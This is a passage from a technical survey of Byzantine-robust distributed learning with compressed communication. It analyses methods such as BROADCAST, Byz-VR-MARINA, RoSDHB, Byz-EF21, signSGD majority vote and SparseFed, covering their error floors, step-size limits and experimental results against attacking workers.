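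Without attackers, the server can use the plain average, which reduces the squared error to 0.09 with 100 workers. Zhu and Ling prove that, for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least some μ > 0), unbiased compression in this setting leaves the error floor unchanged and only slows training, because the step size must be smaller by a factor of 1 + ω. With attackers and the geometric median, the error floor in their result gains a term proportional to ωG², where G² bounds the squared length of the workers' sample gradients, so compression also reduces accuracy.

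### BROADCAST: compressing the distance from a reference

The signal part is large because the workers compress the whole gradient. When training settles, a worker's gradient stops changing, but it doesn't shrink to zero if the worker's data differ from the other workers' data. If the worker compresses only the change, the vector it compresses has a smaller norm, and so does the compression error.

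In BROADCAST, the server and worker i both store the same reference vector hᵢ. One round has four steps:

1. The worker picks a data sample and computes its gradient at the current model. It subtracts the gradient it last stored for that sample, adds the average of all its stored gradients, and stores the new one. This is SAGA, a form of variance reduction, and it gives a gradient gᵢ whose sampling noise vanishes over time.
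2. The worker sends Q(gᵢ − hᵢ).
3. The server reconstructs hᵢ + Q(gᵢ − hᵢ) for every worker, takes the geometric median and moves the model.
4. Both sides add β × Q(gᵢ − hᵢ) to hᵢ, so that the reference follows the gradient.

For strongly convex losses, Zhu and Ling prove that the squared distance from the best model shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order (1 + 6ω)C²ζ²/μ², where C = (2 − 2b/n)/(1 − 2b/n). This floor no longer contains σ² or G², and they conclude that BROADCAST compresses gradients "for free".

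The proof, however, requires ωC² ≤ μ²/(56L²). With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, C² is 7.1. Even on an easy problem, where L is only ten times μ, ω can then be at most 0.000025, so a random-k worker can leave out only one entry in 40,000. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, point out that this is almost no compression. They add that BROADCAST's guaranteed rate is worse than that of ordinary SAGA on a single machine, and that storing a gradient for every data sample takes too much memory for the usual software.

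Zhu and Ling ran their experiments with ω = 9, far outside the range the theorem covers. They trained a logistic regression, a classifier with a strongly convex loss, on two datasets with 54 and 112 features, using 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers. They split the data randomly, so the honest workers' data were similar. The attackers sent random noise around the honest average, three times the honest average with its sign reversed, or a vector that would cancel the honest sum. Compressing gradients directly left large errors under the last two attacks. BROADCAST did slightly better than the same method without compression, which Zhu and Ling attribute to the attackers having to send sparse messages too.

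They also trained a small neural network on MNIST with 180 honest and 20 Byzantine workers. In their accuracy curves, BROADCAST stayed high under all three attacks. A rival method, which discards the longest messages before averaging, lost about 8% in accuracy under sign flipping. None of the tests included the ALIE attack, which would test the argument above more directly.

### Byz-VR-MARINA: compressing the change since the last model

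Gorbunov and colleagues compress a different quantity, the change in a worker's gradient from one model to the next. Every worker keeps the current model x and the server's latest aggregate g. One round of their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, runs as follows:

1. The server sends g and the result of a coin flip that comes up heads with a small probability p.
2. Every worker moves its copy of the model to x − γg, where γ is the step size.
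3. On heads, each honest worker computes the gradient at the new model on all its data and sends it uncompressed. On tails, it draws a small batch of samples, computes how much their average gradient changed between the old model and the new one, and sends that change through Q.
4. On tails, the server adds the old g to every message. It then applies a robust aggregator to get the new g.

In a tails round, the honest workers all start from the same g, so their estimates can differ only in the change they add to it. If the loss is L-smooth, a worker's gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moved. With γ = 0.1/L and an aggregate of length 1, the gradient changes by at most 0.1, so for ω = 9 the signal part is at most 9 × 0.1² = 0.09 instead of 9.

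The errors in g accumulate until the next heads round, which comes after 1/p rounds on average. Honest workers' compression errors are independent and partly cancel, so their squared sum grows like 1/p. Attackers can push in the same direction every round, so the square of their total push grows like 1/p². The theorem's limit on the step size accounts for both effects. Suppose 80 honest workers hold identical data and compute exact changes, with ω = 9 and p = 0.1. The step size may be at most about 1/(63L) if κ = 0.2, compared with about 1/(2.7L) if κ = 0. Attackers therefore multiply the guaranteed training time by about 23, but they cannot stop convergence, which they could do when workers compressed their gradients directly.

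For nonconvex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the squared gradient norm is at most

2Φ/(γT) + 24κζ²/p,

where Φ depends only on the starting point. There is no σ² term, and the theorem needs no bound on sampling noise because the heads rounds use all the data. With identical data the bound goes to zero like 1/T, which is faster than the rate of momentum. If the squared gradient norm is also at least 2μ times the gap to the lowest loss, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to 24κζ²/μ.

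The floor for nonconvex losses contains a factor of 1/p. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend setting p to the smaller of 1/(1 + ω) and the share of its data that a worker uses per batch, so that full gradients account for no more than about half of the total traffic or computation. With ω = 9, the average traffic falls to 19% of the uncompressed amount, but the guaranteed floor is at least ten times higher than for p = 1. With batches of 32 from 10,000 samples, it is about 300 times higher. The factor of 1/p probably comes from the proof rather than the algorithm, because heterogeneity enters g only in heads rounds, and each of those replaces the old error with a new one of order κζ² instead of adding to it.

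Gorbunov and colleagues tested Byz-VR-MARINA with logistic regression on the a9a dataset. In the first experiment, four honest workers and one Byzantine worker each had all the data, and the server used the coordinate-wise median with bucketing in pairs. Only Byz-VR-MARINA kept converging at a constant rate per round under label flipping, sign flipping, ALIE, inner-product manipulation and no attack, both without compression and with random-k compression that kept a tenth of the coordinates. The second experiment split the shuffled data among the honest workers. The text lists 15 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, but the figure captions list 15 workers in total. With compression, Byz-VR-MARINA beat both rivals except under sign flipping, where it needed more passes over the data. Without compression, plain momentum did better under label flipping and sign flipping. The paper reports the gap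 to the lowest loss but no accuracy figures, and it includes no neural network experiments.

The clipping method from the previous section extends Byz-VR-MARINA. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) analyzes that extension, along with variants that never compute a full gradient.

### RoSDHB: the same coordinates for everybody

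The signal part comes both from the length of the vectors workers compress and from their different random choices, which turn even identical gradients into different messages. Suppose every honest worker holds the gradient (1, 1) and keeps one of the two entries, doubled. If they choose independently, about half send (2, 0) and the rest send (0, 2). If the server chooses the same entry for all of them, they all send (2, 0), and any other message must come from an attacker.

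Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, built a method on this idea and called it RoSDHB, for "robust sparsified distributed heavy-ball". Heavy-ball is another name for momentum. A round has five steps:

1. The server picks k random coordinates, the *mask*, and sends it to all workers with the current model.
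2. Each honest worker computes the gradient on all its data and sends the k entries in the mask.
3. For each worker, the server multiplies the received entries by d/k and fills the rest with zeros.
4. The server keeps a momentum vector mᵢ for each worker, with weight β on its old value, and updates it with the filled-in gradient.
5. It applies the robust aggregator to these momentum vectors and moves the model.

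Under a shared mask, the difference between a worker's filled-in gradient and the honest average is d/k times the masked part of gᵢ − ḡ. Its squared length averages (d/k)‖gᵢ − ḡ‖², so the spread is

(1 + ω)S.

The spread no longer includes the signal part, but the compression error remains. In the example, the honest average is (2, 0), which is wrong by (1, −1), whereas independent masks would give an average of about (1, 1). With a shared mask, adding workers no longer reduces the compression error. Attackers can't exploit this error, and because it is unbiased, it averages out over many rounds of small steps.

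Momentum also removes the factor 1 + ω. The proof shows that the spread of the momentum vectors settles at no more than (1 − β)d/k + β times ζ². With the theorem's value of β, this is 1.0005ζ² for any k. The resulting bound on the squared gradient norm is

45(F₀ − F*)/(γT(1 − κB²)) + 216κζ²/(1 − κB²),

where B² allows the workers' disagreement to grow with the gradient, and κB² may be at most 1/7. The floor doesn't depend on the compression at all.

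RoSDHB only requires the average honest loss to be smooth. Its closest rival, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which Rammal and others proposed in 2024 as a successor to Byz-VR-MARINA, also requires a limit on how differently the workers' gradients change as the model moves. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with two workers whose losses are Lx²/2 + x⁴/12 and Lx²/2 − x⁴/12. The average is smooth, but the workers' gradients grow apart without limit. RoSDHB also needs less memory, with each worker storing two vectors of length d instead of the four that Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs.

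The main weakness of RoSDHB's theorem is its small step size, γ ≤ k/(23,200dL), which is 1/(232,000L) when workers send one entry in ten. The matching β averages over about 19,000 rounds, whereas the experiments lasted 250 or 300 rounds and used step sizes tuned by trial. The limit also makes the guaranteed number of rounds grow in proportion to d/k, so workers that send a tenth of the entries for ten times as many rounds save no traffic in total. Byz-DASHA-PAGE has a better bound when attackers are rare and workers are many. Its slowdown is 1 + 4ω(1/√n + √κ) up to constants, which is about 6 for ω = 9, 1,000 workers and κ = 0.01, compared with 10 for RoSDHB.

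In the experiments, compression did save traffic. Gupta and colleagues used 10 honest workers and 1 to 9 Byzantine ones, aggregated with the trimmed mean, and tested the inner-product manipulation and ALIE attacks. They trained a 12,000-parameter network on MNIST for 250 rounds and an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 for 300. The results below are for inner-product manipulation with 1 or 3 attackers.

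| Test | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy, at most 1 entry in 10 kept | over 92.5% | about 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | over 70% | about 44% |
| MNIST accuracy, 1 entry in 10 kept, very different data | 93.7% | 71.9% |

With one gradient entry in ten kept, RoSDHB reached a given accuracy on MNIST in less than a quarter of the rounds that Byz-DASHA-PAGE needed. With three in ten kept, it sent 89% fewer numbers. In some settings, keeping fewer entries also lowered RoSDHB's total traffic, because the number of rounds grew more slowly than d/k, the ratio of all entries to kept entries.

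The CIFAR-10 runs were short. Ten workers with 128 images each per round go through the 50,000 training images fewer than eight times in 300 rounds, and this kind of network reaches far more than 70% accuracy when trained for longer. The comparison therefore shows which method learns faster at the beginning, but is weak evidence about the floors. The runs also used random batches, which the theorem doesn't cover. Gupta and colleagues leave that extension to future work, along with local steps and asynchrony.

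### What an attacker gains by knowing the mask

Byzantine workers receive the mask at the same time as honest workers, before any worker replies. The theorem still holds because the aggregator's bound covers any k values an attacker sends. Knowing the current round's mask therefore does not increase an attacker's influence beyond what κ and the honest spread already allow.

The theorem does not cover attackers who know the masks in advance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the server and the workers can generate the masks from one shared random seed, which avoids sending them. Each Byzantine worker could then compute every future mask at the start of training. The proof averages over each round's mask while holding the model fixed, which is valid only if nobody used knowledge of that mask to influence the model. An attacker who knows which coordinates come next can use its influence in this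 round to steer toward a model where those coordinates misrepresent the gradient. Its influence per round remains limited, so the damage may be small. Sending a fresh seed along with each model avoids the problem and adds only a few bytes.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a shared mask saves communication because workers need not send the positions of their entries, which would take k indices or d extra bits. Workers with different masks could save the same amount by drawing each mask from a seed that the server knows, so the advantage of sharing a mask is the smaller spread.

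### Redundant computation

Compressing changes and sharing a mask both address the signal part, but neither lowers the floor κζ². If the server owns the data and can distribute them freely, it can reduce ζ² by giving the same work to several workers. This approach, *gradient coding*, was first used to cope with slow machines. Earlier versions for Byzantine workers repeat enough work to identify false results and remove the error completely, which requires a lot of computation.

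*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) combines less repetition with a robust aggregator. In its method, LAD, the server divides the data into as many subsets as there are workers and gives every worker a copy of them all. In each round, the server shuffles the subsets around a circle and assigns each worker a random starting point. The worker computes the gradients of a fixed number u of consecutive subsets and sends their average. Every subset therefore goes to u workers, and a Byzantine worker can't keep the same subsets from round to round.

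Averages over more subsets differ less from each other. If ζ² is the spread between the gradients of single subsets, the expected squared distance of a worker's average from the average of all n subsets is

(ζ²/u) × (n − u)/(n − 1).

With 100 workers and u = 10, the spread is ζ²/11, so ten times the computation lowers it by a factor of 11. With u = 100, every worker computes the same gradient and the spread is zero. The lower bound of order (b/n)ζ² from the first section doesn't rule this out, because it applies when each worker's data are fixed. Unlike methods that rely on momentum, LAD also allows the set of Byzantine workers to change in every round.

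In Com-LAD, the compressed version, workers compress their averages before sending them. If they compress independently with an unbiased compressor, repetition reduces S and therefore the (1 + ω)S term of the spread, but the signal part ω‖ḡ‖² stays the same. Full repetition makes the gradients identical, the case in which keeping one entry in ten raised the spread from 0 to 9. A shared mask would remove the signal part, and it would fit this setting well because the server already sends every worker instructions in each round. Repetition is not possible in federated learning, where workers' data are private and must stay where they are.

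## Top-k compression, error feedback and sign voting

*Top-k* sparsification keeps the k entries of a gradient with the largest absolute values and replaces the others with zeros, whereas random sparsification chooses entries regardless of their size. If a worker holds the gradient (3, 1) and may send one entry, top-k always sends (3, 0). The squared error is 1, a tenth of the gradient's squared length of 10. Keeping a random entry without rescaling it gives an average squared error of 5.

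Top-k is biased, because the small entries lose every time, so the constant ω does not describe it. A compressor C is *contractive* if some number α, above 0 and at most 1, satisfies

average of ‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − α)‖x‖²

for every vector x. The number α is the share of the squared length that the compressor is certain to capture. For top-k it is k/d, where d is the number of entries, because the dropped entries are the smallest and their average square cannot exceed that of the whole vector. Top-k captures only this much when all entries have the same size. For (3, 1) the guarantee is one half, but top-1 captures 90%.

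Dividing an unbiased compressor's output by 1 + ω makes the compressor contractive with α = 1/(1 + ω), as Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024) note in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*. A guarantee for contractive compressors therefore also covers random-k with this scaling.

### How plain top-k fails

Top-k can move the model in the wrong direction even when every worker is honest and the server takes a plain average. Suppose three workers hold the gradients (−3, 2, 2), (2, −3, 2) and (2, 2, −3). Their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so a gradient step should lower every parameter. With k = 1, each worker sends only its largest entry by magnitude, so the messages are (−3, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, −3). These average to (−1, −1, −1), so the step raises every parameter instead.

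The three gradients come from the loss ½(−3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃)² and its two rearrangements, whose average is lowest at zero. At the model (t, t, t) all three gradients are t times as large, so the mistake repeats in every round. With a step size of 0.1, compressed training moves the model 10% further from the minimum each round, while uncompressed training brings it 3.3% closer.

As with independent random masks, a robust aggregator can delete entries that only a minority of workers send. Suppose 9 of 25 honest workers send the value 5 for some coordinate and the other 16 send different coordinates, so their values for this one count as 0. The average is 1.8, but the coordinate-wise median is the 13th of the sorted values, which is 0. The server doesn't update the parameter as long as the workers keep making the same choices. If 5 of the 25 workers are Byzantine, at least 13 of the 20 honest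 ones must send values of the same sign before the median is certain to be nonzero.

Top-k has one advantage over independent random masks. Workers with identical gradients choose the same entries, so their messages match exactly. Sampling noise and differences between workers' data both break this match.

### Error feedback and the EF21 rule

*Error feedback* gives each worker a memory of what compression left out. The worker adds the memory to its new gradient, compresses the sum, sends the result and stores the remainder. Small entries accumulate in the memory until they are large enough to send.

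The EF21 rule, which Richtárik and others proposed in 2021, uses the memory differently. Worker i and the server both store the same estimate hᵢ of the worker's gradient. In each round, the worker computes its gradient gᵢ and sends the compressed correction C(gᵢ − hᵢ), which both sides add to hᵢ. The server uses the full estimate hᵢ, even though it receives only a few numbers.

The table applies both rules to a gradient that stays at (3, 1), with one entry per message and every memory starting at zero.

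| Round | Error feedback: message | Error feedback: memory | EF21: message | EF21: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| 5 | (6, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |

With ordinary error feedback, the messages of rounds 2 to 5 add up to (12, 4), exactly four times the gradient, which is good enough for a server that averages over time. A robust aggregator, however, compares messages within a single round, where two honest workers at different points of the cycle might send (0, 4) and (6, 0) for the same gradient. These differences between honest workers' messages never fade, so an attacker can keep hiding its own messages among them. Under EF21, the estimate becomes exact after two messages and stays exact.

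BROADCAST, from the previous section, also compresses the difference from a stored reference. Its unbiased compressor can produce an error larger than the vector it compresses, so BROADCAST must add only a fraction of each message to the reference. EF21 can add the whole message because a contractive compressor's error is always smaller than the vector.

### Why honest estimates draw together

Gradients change during training, so the estimates have to follow them. Call the squared distance between a worker's gradient and its estimate E. If the model moves a distance Δ, the gradient moves by at most LΔ, and the next correction removes at least a share α of the squared difference. Working this through gives

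new E ≤ (1 − α/2) × E + (2/α) × L²Δ².

If the steps keep the same length, E settles at no more than 4L²Δ²/α². With one entry in ten kept and a step size of 0.01/L, this bound is 4% of the squared length of the server's aggregate. Sending a random tenth of each gradient's entries directly would cause an error of 900% of the gradient's squared length.

As training converges, the steps get shorter and E shrinks with them. Each honest worker's estimate then approaches that worker's true gradient. The spread among these estimates falls toward ζ², which comes from differences in the workers' data, or toward zero if all workers hold the same data.

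A Byzantine worker can set its own stored estimate to any vector in d/k rounds, even if the server accepts only k entries per message. This gives it no more influence than it had without compression, because the aggregator's guarantee already allows for b arbitrary vectors. It also can't alter the estimates of honest workers.

Byz-VR-MARINA lacks this separation because every worker adds its compressed change to the server's last aggregate, which attackers have influenced. Rammal and colleagues changed only this step, so that each worker adds the change to its own previous estimate. In their analysis of the new version, Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, the error floor no longer contains the factor 1/p, where p is the probability of an uncompressed round.

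Stored estimates make temporary faults last longer. Suppose a transmission error changes the server's copy from (3, 1) to (1003, 1) while the worker's copy remains (3, 1). The worker computes its corrections from its own copy, so the server's copy stays wrong by 1,000. That worker then counts as Byzantine for the rest of training unless the worker and server occasionally compare their copies.

### Guarantees with exact gradients

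*Byz-EF21* combines the EF21 rule with a robust aggregator. In every round, each honest worker computes the gradient on all its data, and the server aggregates the stored estimates. Rammal and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to reduce the gradient norm to ε grows like (1 + √κ)/(αε²).

Like RoSDHB's, this bound doesn't guarantee any savings in traffic, because sending a tenth of the entries can take ten times as many rounds. Rammal and colleagues also analyze Byz-EF21-BC, a version in which the server compresses the model changes it sends back. If the server also sends one entry in ten, the guaranteed number of rounds grows by another factor of ten. Compression can therefore save traffic only if top-k captures more than its guaranteed share, as it did for (3, 1).

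The floor of Byz-EF21 is (4κ + 2√κ)ζ². Rammal and colleagues state it using the pairwise definition of robustness, whose constant is half of κ for the same aggregator; the figures here use the κ defined in the first section. When attackers are rare, the √κ term makes the floor larger than the lower bound, which is of order κζ². This term appears to come from how the proof divides the error between the aggregator and the compressor. A different division would give a floor of 8κζ² but require a slightly smaller step size.

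*Byz-DASHA-PAGE*, from the same paper, uses unbiased compressors and avoids computing a full gradient in every round. Each worker keeps a running estimate of its gradient and a compressed copy that the server also holds. In most rounds the worker updates the estimate from a small batch, but with a small probability it recomputes the gradient on all its data. It then sends a compressed message containing the latest change in the estimate and a correction for old compression errors. Unlike in Byz-VR-MARINA, workers never send a full vector.

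With this design, the slowdowns from sampling and compression also add instead of multiplying. With 10,000 samples per worker, batches of 32 and ω = 9, the slowdown factor is √10 × √312.5, or about 56, for Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0 and 9 + 100/32, or about 12, for Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

Rammal and colleagues compared both methods with the original Byz-VR-MARINA by training a classifier on a dataset of phishing websites. They used 16 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, and aggregated with the coordinate-wise median and bucketing. Both new methods converged faster under sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation, and Byz-DASHA-PAGE was the fastest when workers had identical data. When their data differed, Byz-VR-MARINA stopped further from the solution and fluctuated more. The test covered only one small problem with few attackers, and Gupta and colleagues later found Byz-DASHA-PAGE far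 behind RoSDHB on image networks.

### Guarantees with sampled gradients

Computing a gradient on all the data in each round is too slow for most large models, so training usually uses small batches. EF21 does not work well with small batches on its own, because the noise in the gradient changes completely from one round to the next and the stored estimate keeps shifting to follow it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, solve this by compressing the worker's momentum. A round of their method, Byz-EF21-SGDM, has four steps:

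1. The server applies the robust aggregator to the stored estimates, moves the model and sends it out.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient on a batch of any size, even a single sample, and updates its momentum vector with weight w = 1 − β on the new gradient.
3. The worker compresses the difference between its momentum and its stored estimate, sends the result and updates the estimate.
4. The server updates its copy of the estimate.

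Fresh noise of variance σ² adds only w²σ² to the vector that the worker must transmit. With w = 0.01, that is a ten-thousandth of the noise. Liu and colleagues prove that the squared gradient norm is at most a starting term that shrinks with the number of rounds, plus 18κζ², plus

(24w³(6κ + 1)/α² + 6w²(6κ + 1)/α + 3w/(n − b) + 18κw) × σ².

As with uncompressed momentum, all four noise terms vanish if w and the step size shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. This leaves the floor 18κζ² and the rate T^(−1/2).

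*Byz-DM21*, by Li and colleagues, passes the momentum through a second running average before compressing it. For small w, this halves the noise variance, but a single average with weight w/2 would do the same with no greater average delay. The larger benefit is that fresh noise enters the transmitted vector with variance w⁴σ² instead of w²σ², which leaves smaller random changes for the compressed updates to track. A variant, *Byz-VR-DM21*, adds the momentum form of variance reduction.

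The table gives the guarantees up to constants that don't depend on the number of rounds. The last column shows the largest step size the theorems allow with exact gradients, κ = 0.2, one entry in ten kept, 80 honest workers and equally smooth losses.

| Method | Data per round | Rounds to reach gradient norm ε, leading term | Floor | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-EF21 | All | (1 + √κ)/(αε²) | (4κ + 2√κ)ζ² | 1/(260L) |
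| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Small batch, occasionally all | (1 + (ω + sampling cost)(1/√(n − b) + √κ))/ε² | (4κ + 2√(κ/(n − b)))ζ² | 1/(38L) |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | Any batch | σ²(κ + 1/(n − b))/ε⁴ | 18κζ² | 1/(210L) |
| Byz-DM21 | Any batch | σ²(κ + 1 + 1/(n − b))/ε⁴ | 32κζ² | 1/(990L) |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | Any batch, two gradients per sample | σ(√(κ + 1) + 1/√(n − b))/ε³ | 32κζ² | 1/(1,300L) |

All of these methods require the server to store a vector the size of the model for each worker. For an 11-million-parameter network in 32-bit precision, that takes 0.9 gigabytes for 20 workers and 44 gigabytes for 1,000. The estimates for workers that rarely take part would also come from much older models.

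Liu and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, describe their floors as smaller than those of earlier methods. This is true of how the floors scale, since κ is smaller than √κ when attackers are rare. With the constants included, a floor of 18κ is smaller than that of Byz-EF21 only when κ is below about 0.02, which even the best possible aggregator achieves only when fewer than 2% of workers are Byzantine. A floor of 32κ is smaller than that of Byz-EF21 only when κ is below 0.005.

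Byz-DM21 also has a weaker leading term than the simpler method it extends, Byz-EF21-SGDM. When nobody attacks and the server takes a plain average, κ is zero, and the noise terms of Byz-EF21-SGDM shrink as the number of workers grows. Li and colleagues claim the same for Byz-DM21, but their theorem contains a term 28wσ² that doesn't depend on the number of workers. For κ = 0.2, w = 0.01, one entry in ten kept and 80 honest workers, the noise part of the bound is 0.88σ², compared with 0.055σ² for Byz-EF21-SGDM. The case for adding the second average therefore depends on experiments.

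### The experiments with error feedback

Liu and colleagues split the data evenly among 20 workers, 9 of them Byzantine. On a9a, they used a batch size of 1 and one entry per message. Byz-EF21-SGDM reached a low training loss faster than Byz-VR-MARINA and two simpler methods in every combination of three aggregators and four attacks.

They also trained a small image network on 5% of FEMNIST, sending one entry in ten per message. Test accuracy was about 80% without attackers, between 74.7% and 78.0% under sign flipping, label flipping and inner-product manipulation, and between 70.3% and 70.8% under ALIE. With 9 attackers among 20 workers, κ can't be lower than 4.5, so the guaranteed floor is at least 81ζ². The method did much better in practice than the theorem guarantees, at least on data split evenly among the workers.

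Li and colleagues trained on a9a with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and gave the workers different parts of the data. Their two methods, Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21, reached low training loss faster than Byz-EF21-SGDM and Byz-VR-MARINA. Byz-VR-DM21, which uses variance reduction, was the fastest and also kept the honest spread lowest during training. Byz-DM21 had about the same honest spread as Byz-VR-MARINA without using any full gradients.

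Both sets of experiments used top-k for the error-feedback methods and random-k for most of the other methods, because each theorem covers only certain compressors. The comparison with Byz-VR-MARINA therefore reflects the effects of both the compressor and the algorithm. When each worker sends a single entry, as on a9a, choosing the largest one probably accounts for much of the difference.

The attacks Liu and colleagues tested may also be weaker than they could be. The attackers applied ALIE and inner-product manipulation to the compressed corrections, but the aggregator compares the accumulated estimates. An attacker who tracked the honest estimates could keep its own estimate at the edge of their spread.

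### Filtering by length

Ghosh and others took a simpler approach in 2020 and 2021. Their server drops the messages with the largest norms and averages the rest, which requires very little computation. Rammal and colleagues call Byz-EF21 the first provably robust method with error feedback, although they also cite a 2021 paper by Ghosh and others on Byzantine-robust learning with error feedback.

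Length filtering stops a worker that sends enormous values, but it can't detect a wrong direction. Suppose all honest workers send the same gradient g and the b attackers send −0.99g. The attackers' messages are the shortest, so a server that drops the b longest removes only honest ones. The average of the rest is about (n − 3b)/(n − b) times g. This is about half of g when one worker in five is Byzantine, and it points backward when more than a third are. A median would return exactly g. In Zhu and Ling's MNIST test, such a filter also lost accuracy under sign flipping.

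### Voting with signs

In *signSGD with majority vote*, each worker sends only the signs of its gradient's entries, and the server sends back the majority sign for each coordinate. Every parameter then moves by the same fixed amount in the direction opposite to its majority sign. Each coordinate takes 1 bit instead of 32 both to and from the server, and no worker has more than one vote per coordinate.

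The vote ignores the size of the gradient, which can be a problem even without an attacker. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, but its sign is negative nine times out of ten, so adding workers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

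Their proof rules this out by assuming that the noise in each gradient entry has a distribution with a single peak and is symmetric about its mean. Let S be the size of the true gradient entry divided by the standard deviation of its noise. The probability that a worker's sign is wrong is at most ½ − S/(2√3) when S is below about 1.15, and at most 2/(9S²) when S is larger. A worker's sign is therefore right more than half the time for any nonzero gradient entry, however small. The noise approximately met this condition when measured at three points early in the training of an image network on CIFAR-10.

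When the gradient is small compared with the noise, honest workers' signs are right only slightly more often than not (say, 55% of the time), so a few attackers can decide the vote.

| The 25 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 25 honest workers | 69% |
| 20 honest workers, and 5 that reverse their own noisy sign | 62% |
| 20 honest workers, and 5 that always vote for the wrong sign | 25% |

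In the last case, the honest workers cast on average 11 right votes and 9 wrong ones, and the attackers' votes make it 11 against 14. Adding more workers doesn't help if the share of attackers stays the same. With 250 workers, 50 of them such attackers, the majority is right less than 2% of the time. Honest signs must be right more than 62.5% of the time to win on average. For normally distributed noise, this requires a gradient entry about a third as large as the noise's standard deviation, and smaller entries move the wrong way.

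The robustness theorem of Bernstein and colleagues covers only the attackers in the middle row. Their "blind" adversary may rescale, reverse or randomize its own gradient, but it must choose how before seeing the gradient, so it can't find the correct sign and vote against it, as a Byzantine worker can. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that this model is not the most general and present it as a model of network faults.

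The noise term in the gradient bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2b/n), which is 1.7 when one worker in five is an attacker and 7 when three in seven are. The theorem also requires each worker's batch to be as large as the total number of rounds, so a thousand rounds need a million samples per worker. Large batches make the signs reliable, which also helps against fully Byzantine workers. The theorem assumes that all workers estimate the same gradient, so it doesn't cover workers with different data.

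In their largest robustness test, Bernstein and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network on ImageNet with seven machines, up to three of which reversed their signs. The network still learned with three attackers, although training became slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the step size. On CIFAR-10, voting lost accuracy more gradually than Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected messages. Multi-Krum failed completely once there were more than the two attackers it was set to tolerate. Both tests used blind attackers.

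Sign voting cut ImageNet training time by about 25% on up to 15 machines, with a slight loss in accuracy. Communication was often only about four times as fast as with standard software, partly because compression takes time.

Workers can also send signs without voting. Multiplying a vector's signs by the average absolute value of its entries gives a contractive compressor. For example, it maps (3, 1) to (2, 2), which captures 80% of the squared length. The EF21 methods can use this compressor with a robust aggregator, so they don't need the condition on the noise.

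### Sparsifying the server's update

Compression by the workers gives attackers more room because it makes honest messages differ more. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) argue in *SparseFed* that compression by the server leaves attackers less room. Each device clips its update to a maximum length and sends it. The server takes a plain average, adds it to a memory of earlier leftovers, changes only the k parameters with the largest totals and keeps the rest in memory. Because the server sparsifies after aggregation, sparsification can't increase the spread of the messages.

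Panda and colleagues are mainly concerned with *targeted poisoning*, in which attackers make the model misclassify particular inputs while its overall accuracy stays high. They argue that attackers need to change different parameters from those that honest devices change most. The attackers' parameters then rarely get into the top k, and clipping prevents attackers from forcing them in.

The underlying theorem bounds the distance between the final poisoned model and the model that training would have produced without attackers. Each round's disturbance affects later gradients, so the bound grows like (1 + qw)^Λ. Here Λ is the sum of all step sizes, q measures how strongly one parameter affects another's gradient, and w is the number of parameters that can differ in a round. Sparsification reduces w from d to 2k.

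The improvement is large, but the bound is still useless for networks of the size Panda and colleagues tested. With 7 million parameters, k = 1,000, Λ = 10 and q = ¼, the value they derive for a single-layer network, the factor falls from about 10⁶² to 10²⁷. The theorem also limits the sum of the absolute values in the attackers' contribution, whereas clipping limits its Euclidean length. With 7 million parameters, the sum can be up to about 2,600 times the length.

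The server's memory also weakens the argument that the parameters attackers push stay out of the top k. If attackers push a parameter by 0.01 in every round and honest updates to it cancel out, the memory for that parameter reaches 1 after 100 rounds. The parameter eventually enters the top k and the server applies the whole accumulated push, so sparsification delays the attack without reducing its total effect.

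SparseFed nevertheless did far better than clipping alone in the experiments. On three of the four datasets, Panda and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices, each with images of a single class, and sampled 100 per round. Two percent of devices were attackers, who all sent the same update. For FEMNIST they simulated 35,000 devices and sampled 35. The table shows how often the final model gave the attackers' chosen wrong answers. All methods included clipping. Bulyan selects messages with Krum and then trims them.

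| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the final distance between the poisoned and unattacked models was also less than half as large for SparseFed as for the others. These results come from SparseFed's designers and suggest that sparsification hinders targeted attacks over training runs of this length, though the theorem doesn't establish why.

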